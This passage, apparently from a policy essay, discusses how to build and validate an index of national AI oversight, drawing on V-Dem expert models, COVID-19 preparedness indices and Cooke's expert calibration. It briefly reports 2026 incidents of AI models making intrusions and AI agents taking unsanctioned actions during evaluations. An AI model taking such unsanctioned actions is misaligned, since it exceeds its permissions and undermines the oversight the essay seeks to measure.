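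*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and grouped them by whether they see AI as a controllable tool or see future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers rated the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. Yet 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

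The evidence for two separate camps is weak. Field inferred them from correlations between beliefs, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between two extremes. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and about ten of those were safety researchers. He also asked about AI itself, so the answers don't show which regulations either group would prefer.

### How the model treats a minority view

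Suppose five raters answer an index question, "How strong is this country's oversight of frontier AI?" Four think oversight depends mainly on legal powers, and the fifth thinks it depends mainly on testing. All five know the facts and answer carefully.

| Regime | Each of the four | The fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Strong powers, little testing | 3 | 1 |
| Weak powers, much testing | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
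| Both | 3 | 3 |

The fifth rater's answers correlate at only 0.41 with the others'. Different thresholds can't explain this disagreement, because the fifth rater is stricter about the first regime and more lenient about the second. Pemstein and colleagues write that the model "largely assumes away" other systematic differences between raters, so it would treat the disagreement as error and estimate a low reliability for the fifth rater.

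If the four raters had a $\beta$ of 1.5 and the fifth had a $\beta$ of 0.5, the fifth would have about 3 percent of the total weight, compared with 20 percent in a plain average. If four raters had cared about testing and one about powers, the model would instead have discounted the one who cared about powers. The score would depend on who happened to be recruited, and the credible interval would not reflect this.

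Some experts might even rank regimes in the opposite order from others. For example, an expert who fears that compulsory testing will protect large companies from smaller rivals could give a lower rating to a regime that requires more of it. V-Dem's model doesn't allow a negative $\beta$, so it would treat this expert's ratings as nearly uninformative.

Specific items avoid most of this problem. Raters can agree that a public body tests models only when the developer consents, even if they disagree about whether that is enough. Their disagreement then affects the weights given to the items, which readers can see, rather than the ratings.

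### One score or several

V-Dem publishes separate electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices of democracy because schools of thought value different things about it. It also wanted indices for majoritarian and consensual democracy, but couldn't find a coherent way to measure either in full.

An AI index could likewise publish a score for each part of oversight, then combine the scores in more than one way. In the invented example below, the first school of thought holds that finding dangers is the hard part, and gives testing and staff 40 percent of the weight each. The second holds that companies act only when forced to, and gives powers and incident reporting 40 percent each. Both give the other two parts 10 percent each.

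| | Regime X | Regime Y | Regime Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Technical staff | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Legal powers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Incident reporting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| First school | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Second school | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

A single score with equal weights puts Y slightly ahead of X, although neither school thinks the two are close. Separate scores are also more useful to a legislator because they show what each regime lacks.

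Publishing several scores has drawbacks too. A government will quote whichever score makes it look best, and journalists will probably want a single ranking. Someone also has to decide which schools of thought should get their own index, and the surveys don't provide an answer. Saeri and colleagues found concerns spread over many risks, so two schools may be too few. Publishing the component scores with their uncertainty would at least let readers apply their own weights.

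Many comparisons don't need an agreed formula for combining the parts. Regime Z scores below X and Y on every part, so it comes last under any rule that rewards improvement in each part. The choice of weights affects how two regimes rank only when each is ahead on some part, as with Britain and the EU.

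## How scores can be tested when catastrophes are rare

Readers will assume that a higher score means more safety, whatever formula an index uses. Testing this directly, by checking whether highly rated regimes have fewer AI catastrophes, could take centuries.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent under one regime and 1 percent under another. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.990 under the first and 0.904 under the second, so ten quiet years favor the first by a ratio of

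$$\frac{0.999^{10}}{0.99^{10}}\approx 1.09$$

Someone who initially thought a country was equally likely to have either regime would move from 50 percent to 52 percent in favor of the safer one. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet years. Ten quiet years can't even rule out a very high risk, because they would still happen about 6 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 25 percent.

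Pooling thirty countries over ten years would not produce 300 independent country-years of evidence, because the harm crosses borders. A model trained in California could help someone release a pathogen in Asia, and people would die in countries that had no authority over the developer. It would also be unclear which regime had failed if AISI had tested the model and the developer had sold it in the EU.

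Risk also depends on which developers a country hosts. Suppose one country hosts ten developers, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and another hosts a single developer with a 0.5 percent chance. The first country's oversight makes each developer five times safer, yet a catastrophe is about twice as likely to start there. A country that hosts no developers could have a perfect record without any oversight.

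### Why expert risk estimates are not outcome data

Experts have estimated how likely AI catastrophes are, but these estimates may be a poor substitute for actual outcomes. In the MIT-led survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew well. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, within five years. Experts answered once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

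| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts' estimates averaged at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". TechTarget, a trade publication, nonetheless wrote that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning".

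Checking expert ratings against these figures would compare one set of opinions with another. An expert who thinks governments are doing too little may rate oversight as weak and the risk as high, so the two answers would agree even if both were wrong. The survey also asked about the whole world, so it has no national figures to compare with a ranking. The fall from 21.5 to 12 percent does not measure what regulation achieves either, because each expert imagined their own set of precautions.

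Saeri and colleagues also caution that they chose specialists in AI risk, who may be worse calibrated than forecasters with a proven record, and that worried experts may have been more willing to take part. They add that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, although the tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths.

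The estimates will be partly testable in 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then, we should expect at least 1.8 of them to do so on average. But if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, there would still be a 15 percent chance that none did. If no catastrophes happened by 2030, that would therefore count somewhat against the experts' estimates, but it would not show which countries had good oversight.

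### Tests that do not need a catastrophe

The easiest check is to have specialists review the items before anyone answers them. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft of the severity scale, and found that its $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss was too low because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion, but a loss of $50 billion is now too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

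Reviewers would probably find a similar gap between answers 2 and 3 in the example item. A regime that requires checks for some models and can delay their release does more than answer 2 describes but doesn't meet the conditions for 3. Reviewers can find unclear or irrelevant questions, but their review can't show whether the answers are true.

Comparing an index with other measures is also easy, but agreement can be misleading. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared two measures of how well countries had prepared for epidemics. The measures had a correlation of 0.82, which before 2020 would have looked like good evidence for both. Yet neither predicted COVID-19 deaths up to July 2020 well. Their correlations with deaths were 0.31 and 0.37, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not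 fewer. If an AI index agreed with existing indices, the reason might similarly be only that they all give higher scores to governments that publish documents.

Another test is whether an index scores clear cases correctly. South Africa, where Schwab and colleagues confirmed that there were no relevant duties in any of their four areas, should come near the bottom on legal powers. A regime that everyone considers strong is harder to find, so the index's designers could borrow one from another industry by asking raters how far their country's drug regulator checks new medicines before sale. If the regulator must approve every medicine and raters still give it a 1, something is wrong with the scale or with the raters. But even a crude index could pass this test, and passing it would not show whether Britain belongs above the EU.

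Later enforcement can help with these closer comparisons because it happens much more often than catastrophes. Suppose a strong regime takes formal action against a developer in 60 percent of years and a weak one in 20 percent. A single year with such an action favors a strong regime over a weak one by 3 to 1. That is more evidence than 100 years without a catastrophe gives in the earlier example, where the ratio is about 2.5 to 1.

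The ratings have to be made before the events used to test them. Raters who already knew that the European Commission had sent formal requests to developers in August 2026 could not claim to have predicted them. Britain lacks such formal powers, so a fair test would also have to count informal results when they become public, such as a developer postponing a release at AISI's request.

### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

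Incidents and near misses provide evidence about how officials act under pressure. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. The European Commission then sent its first formal requests 22 days after gaining its enforcement powers, and it was still asking questions in November. This suggests that the Commission was willing to use its mildest power fairly quickly, but it is little evidence of whether the Commission would restrict a model.

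The Commission also learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that the EU's incident reporting worked poorly. The law may be more at fault than the officials, because it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models still being tested. A rater should therefore lower the EU's score for incident reporting but not necessarily its score for enforcement.

California's response is harder to judge from outside, because the public can't request companies' incident reports. If a developer had promptly reported an incident in July, the public might have seen no sign of it until the state's first anonymized summary in 2027. A scorer could easily conclude that only Brussels had responded, even if California had known first.

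Near misses can be informative too. The Trump administration issued an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models amid reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. TechTarget called the order one of the most significant government actions on AI to date, but noted that "it took a cybersecurity scare to produce it". Raters could reasonably see the order as a quick response or as a sign that the government had been unprepared.

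Counting incidents would be much less useful than examining how countries respond to them. Britain's AISI could report nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents only because it runs evaluations. A country that runs none has no such actions to report, so a simple count would penalize Britain for its evaluations.

Records from the COVID-19 pandemic show how large this distortion can be. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported deaths with estimated actual deaths through the end of 2021. High-income countries had recorded about 75 percent of their estimated COVID-19 deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. After adjustment for income, a 10 percent higher preparedness score was associated with a 10.6 percent higher rate of recording deaths and a 14.9 percent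 higher rate of recording infections.

If AI incidents followed the same pattern, the safer regime could easily have more recorded incidents. Suppose one regime has 20 serious incidents and records 75 percent of them, while another has 60 and records 10 percent. The public record would list 15 incidents for the first and 6 for the second.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The closest test of a similar index comes from public health. The Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, based on public information. It first appeared in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 spread around the world. Within two years, COVID-19 had caused enough deaths in enough countries for researchers to compare the index's scores with outcomes.

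According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed its first real test in most published studies. But the results depended on the period studied. For major EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and deaths per person early in the pandemic, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, in the expected direction.

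Two differences between countries could have made preparedness look harmful. Well-prepared countries counted more of their deaths, and they also tended to be richer and have older populations, which were more vulnerable to the virus. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, and divided them by the number a country would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate:

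$$\text{mortality ratio}=\frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of people in age group $i$, and $u_i$ is the US death rate for that group. For example, if the US rate were 0.1 percent for younger people and 2 percent for older people, a country with 9 million younger and 1 million older people would have 29,000 expected deaths. If 58,000 people actually died, its ratio would be 2.

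Across 183 countries, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. When the researchers also adjusted for income, a five-point higher score was associated with a 0.21 lower mortality ratio.

However, this result depended on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the association using figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), but it disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They argue that those two sources rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would make countries that undercount look better. But where records are poor, IHME also has to model deaths, using other facts about each country. If those facts overlap with what the GHS Index measures, the model could produce part of the correlation. One of the study's authors also worked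 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

Even studies that used IHME's estimates reached different conclusions. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) separated infection rates from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more conditions, including obesity, air pollution and altitude. Across 177 countries, they found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either outcome. Countries with more trust and less corruption had fewer infections. If that relationship is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have reduced global infections by 40 percent.

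General state capacity could explain some of the index's apparent success. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the "risk environment" category had the strongest correlation. This category covers matters such as political stability and government effectiveness rather than preparations for epidemics. It was also the only category still associated with lower mortality when they used the other two sources of death estimates.

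Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, split 59 countries into advanced and emerging economies. Across all 59, higher index scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within each group, the association was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real effect, but the result is also what we would expect if the index mainly separates richer countries from poorer ones.

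| Study | Outcome | Did countries with higher scores do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Deaths per million up to July 2020 | No |
| Goldschmidt | Deaths per person in major EU countries and the UK | No at first, yes by July 2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | Adjusted infection rates and deaths per infection | No meaningful association |
| Ledesma and colleagues (2023) | Excess deaths, adjusted for age and income | Yes with one source of estimates, no with two others |
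| Ledesma and colleagues (2024) | Infections, adjusted for undercounting and income | Yes, 100 and 300 days after the first case |
| Jang and colleagues | Excess deaths compared with the earlier trend | Yes in 2020 and 2021 overall, but mostly not within economic groups |

Researchers still disagree about whether pandemic preparedness indexes work, even after COVID-19 killed millions of people across nearly every country, so a handful of AI incidents will not settle whether an AI oversight index works. Anyone testing such an index should choose the outcomes and adjustments in advance, because different choices led to opposite conclusions about COVID-19. They should also check whether the index predicts anything that a general measure of government effectiveness does not.

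### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Analysts can also test the raters instead of the scores. V-Dem's model estimates experts' reliability from the pattern of ratings, so an expert who is right when the others are wrong can look unreliable. Roger Cooke's classical model instead scores experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

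For each seed question, an expert usually gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the first, a 50 percent chance that it is below the second, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values will fall into them, which for 20 questions means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values.

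The model measures how far an expert's results depart from this pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic as

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_k$ is the share of true values in range $k$, and $p_k$ is the share that should be there. The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who says that a regulator will send between zero and a million requests is safe but useless. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts often give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

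Here are three invented experts who each answer 20 questions:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Accuracy score | Information score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.02% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true values fall outside C's 90 percent intervals. C therefore has almost no influence, even if A and B disagree with C for bad reasons.

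Experts seem to need this kind of check. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results overall than weighting them equally.

The method's inventor co-wrote that review. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that earlier tests evaluated the method with its own formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Later research has used new questions, which is a fairer test. The 2022 paper also describes an experiment at a technical training institution where teachers scored better than students on technical questions, so the scores reflect some real expertise.

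### Seed questions for AI oversight

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends predictions over questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field over those from neighboring ones. For AI oversight, suitable questions might include:

- How many incidents will California's first annual summary cover?
- How many formal requests to developers will the AI Office announce by the end of June 2027?
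- How many of the next ten frontier models will AISI examine before release, according to their developers?
- How many days will pass between the next publicly known intrusion by an AI agent and a regulator's first formal request?

If every expert predicted too few formal requests, the results would reveal a shared bias that measuring agreement between raters could not. But good experts can also score poorly when the questions are related. Another serious incident in 2027, for example, could raise the number of requests, reports and tests together. An expert who had judged the uncertainty of each question correctly might then miss most of them because of that one event.

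The standard accuracy score is calculated as if the seed questions were independent. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, it rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts at a cutoff meant to reject 5 percent. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the invented example provided only as much information as 12 independent ones, expert B's accuracy score would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and B's share of the weight from 14 to 31 percent. Adding more questions helps less and less. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

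Language models can answer many more seed questions than people can. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combined the answers of several models on a standard test of knowledge. With five seed questions per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.85 percent correct answers, slightly fewer than the 86.52 percent from a rival scheme, global weighting. With fifty, Cooke's weights reached 87.42 percent and global weighting 86.78 percent. The gains were small, and AI oversight has few questions with known answers, unlike an exam.

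A larger problem is that good seed questions need public answers. Someone who reads the news closely might predict the number of formal requests very well without knowing whether AISI's tests are thorough, while a former AISI employee might know how thorough they are but be poor at forecasting what Brussels will do. An index could therefore use seed scores to adjust V-Dem's model modestly. It would start with a somewhat higher $\beta$ for raters who did well on the seed questions, instead of the same assumption for everyone, and the ratings could then raise or lower that value.

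### Whether to publish an untested ranking

An untested ranking could do harm by reassuring people who should be worried. The United States had the highest GHS score in the world, but its age-adjusted mortality ratio was the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 study. A government at the top of an AI ranking could use its position to argue against new laws, and people might not discover the mistake until a catastrophe happened. Warnings beside the scores may not help much, since TechTarget called the MIT-led survey's estimates "hard numbers" despite the survey's footnote. On this view, the makers of an index should keep the ranking private until it has correctly predicted some outcome.

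Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend publishing preparedness measures despite their poor record of prediction. They argue that these measures exist to find gaps that governments can fill, not to predict deaths. A good response may require laboratories and emergency plans, but it also requires competent leaders and public trust. Countries can't hold one another accountable for leadership or trust, but they can ask why a laboratory is missing. They also doubt that prediction is a fair test in a complex system where conditions keep changing.

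Their argument is stronger for AI because waiting for outcomes could mean waiting for centuries or for a disaster. Legislators have to decide now whether a regulator needs access to models. Without published ratings, they would still compare countries, but less carefully. Publishing the ratings also lets governments and other experts point out mistakes.

This argument supports publishing countries' gaps more than it supports ranking them. A legislator can learn that Britain has no power to stop a release without knowing whether Britain is fourth or ninth. Even the claim that a capacity is necessary implies a prediction that countries without it will rarely do well. An index's publisher could release ratings item by item, with credible intervals and no overall ranking, and announce in advance what would count against them. For example, the publisher might rate the EU above Britain on stopping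 dangerous releases. If developers then delayed releases at AISI's request over the next few years, while the AI Office never restricted a model despite serious incidents, the publisher would have to explain the discrepancy or revise the rating.
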